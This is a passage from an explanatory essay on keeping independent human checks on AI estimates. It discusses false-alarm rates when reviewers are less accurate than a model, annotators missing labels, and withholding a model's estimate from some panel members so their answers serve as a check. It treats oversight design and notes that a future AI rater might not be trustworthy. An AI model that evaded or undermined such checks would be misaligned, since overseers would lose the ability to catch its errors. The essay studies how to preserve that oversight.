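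Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest, so there is still time to specify what reviewers should see before they answer.

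### When the model is better than its reviewers

The main objection to independent human checks is that they produce many false alarms when the model is more accurate than the reviewers. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and the majority vote of unaided raters was wrong on about 292. Each sentence was either accurate or not, so whenever the raters and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The AI was therefore right in about 167 more of these disagreements than the raters were. If the raters had caught half of the AI's mistakes, about 63, they would also have raised about 230 false alarms, nearly four for every mistake they caught.

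Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a review always finds the right answer, checking every disagreement is worthwhile when catching one mistake is worth more than about five reviews. A mistake about a vaccine's safety would easily justify that effort, but a trivial error in a chatbot's reply probably would not. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to stop looking carefully.

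False alarms may be especially common for rare dangers, since people who answer in percentages often overstate small risks, as they seem to have done in the survey on human extinction. The panel's 18% could partly reflect this error. A ministry that asks about many small risks might do better to compare the panel's and the model's estimates in "1 in X" form and set its threshold as a ratio.

Reviewers may also be unable to judge well without help. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled more than 10,000 pieces of text for what they revealed about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. An expert later relabelled some of the texts and found that the original annotators were right nearly every time they applied a label, but that for most labels they had missed many cases, often around half. A language model had caught some of these, including an Italian speaker's complaint that something didn't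 look vegetarian. The relabelled texts were ones on which the people and the model had disagreed, so these results overstate how much people miss in general. Still, independence alone doesn't make reviewers a good check on a model, because they can reach their own views and still judge badly.

Jain and colleagues expect people to need more help as models take on work that few people can evaluate. They also expect it to become harder to find experts who can supply the right answers for testing. They still want people to stay involved because people may keep some strengths that complement AI's, human values change, and a future AI rater might not be trustworthy. The last reason limits how far a model's accuracy can justify deferring to it. A good record on past questions is a reason to trust a model on similar new ones, but it is much weaker evidence about situations the record doesn't cover,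 where an independent check is most useful.

A ministry could show the model's 2% estimate to 20 panel members and withhold it from the other five, whose answers would serve as the check. If those five know too little to judge unaided, the ministry could give them the model's sources but not its estimate, as in the evidence-only condition. Their answers would then reflect any gaps in those sources, but the five members wouldn't start from the model's conclusion.

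A small group does raise more false alarms. Suppose the model's estimate is exactly right and the probability is near the middle of the scale. With the errors assumed earlier (a shared error of 5 points and individual errors of 20), the average of 25 unaided members would still be at least 10 points away from the model's estimate about 12% of the time, and the average of five about a third of the time. The ministry could set a wider gap for the smaller group, or ask its members for their reasons before ordering a full review. Reasons are easier to check than a number such as 18% on its own. For example, the ministry could check a report of contamination at the factory with a phone call.
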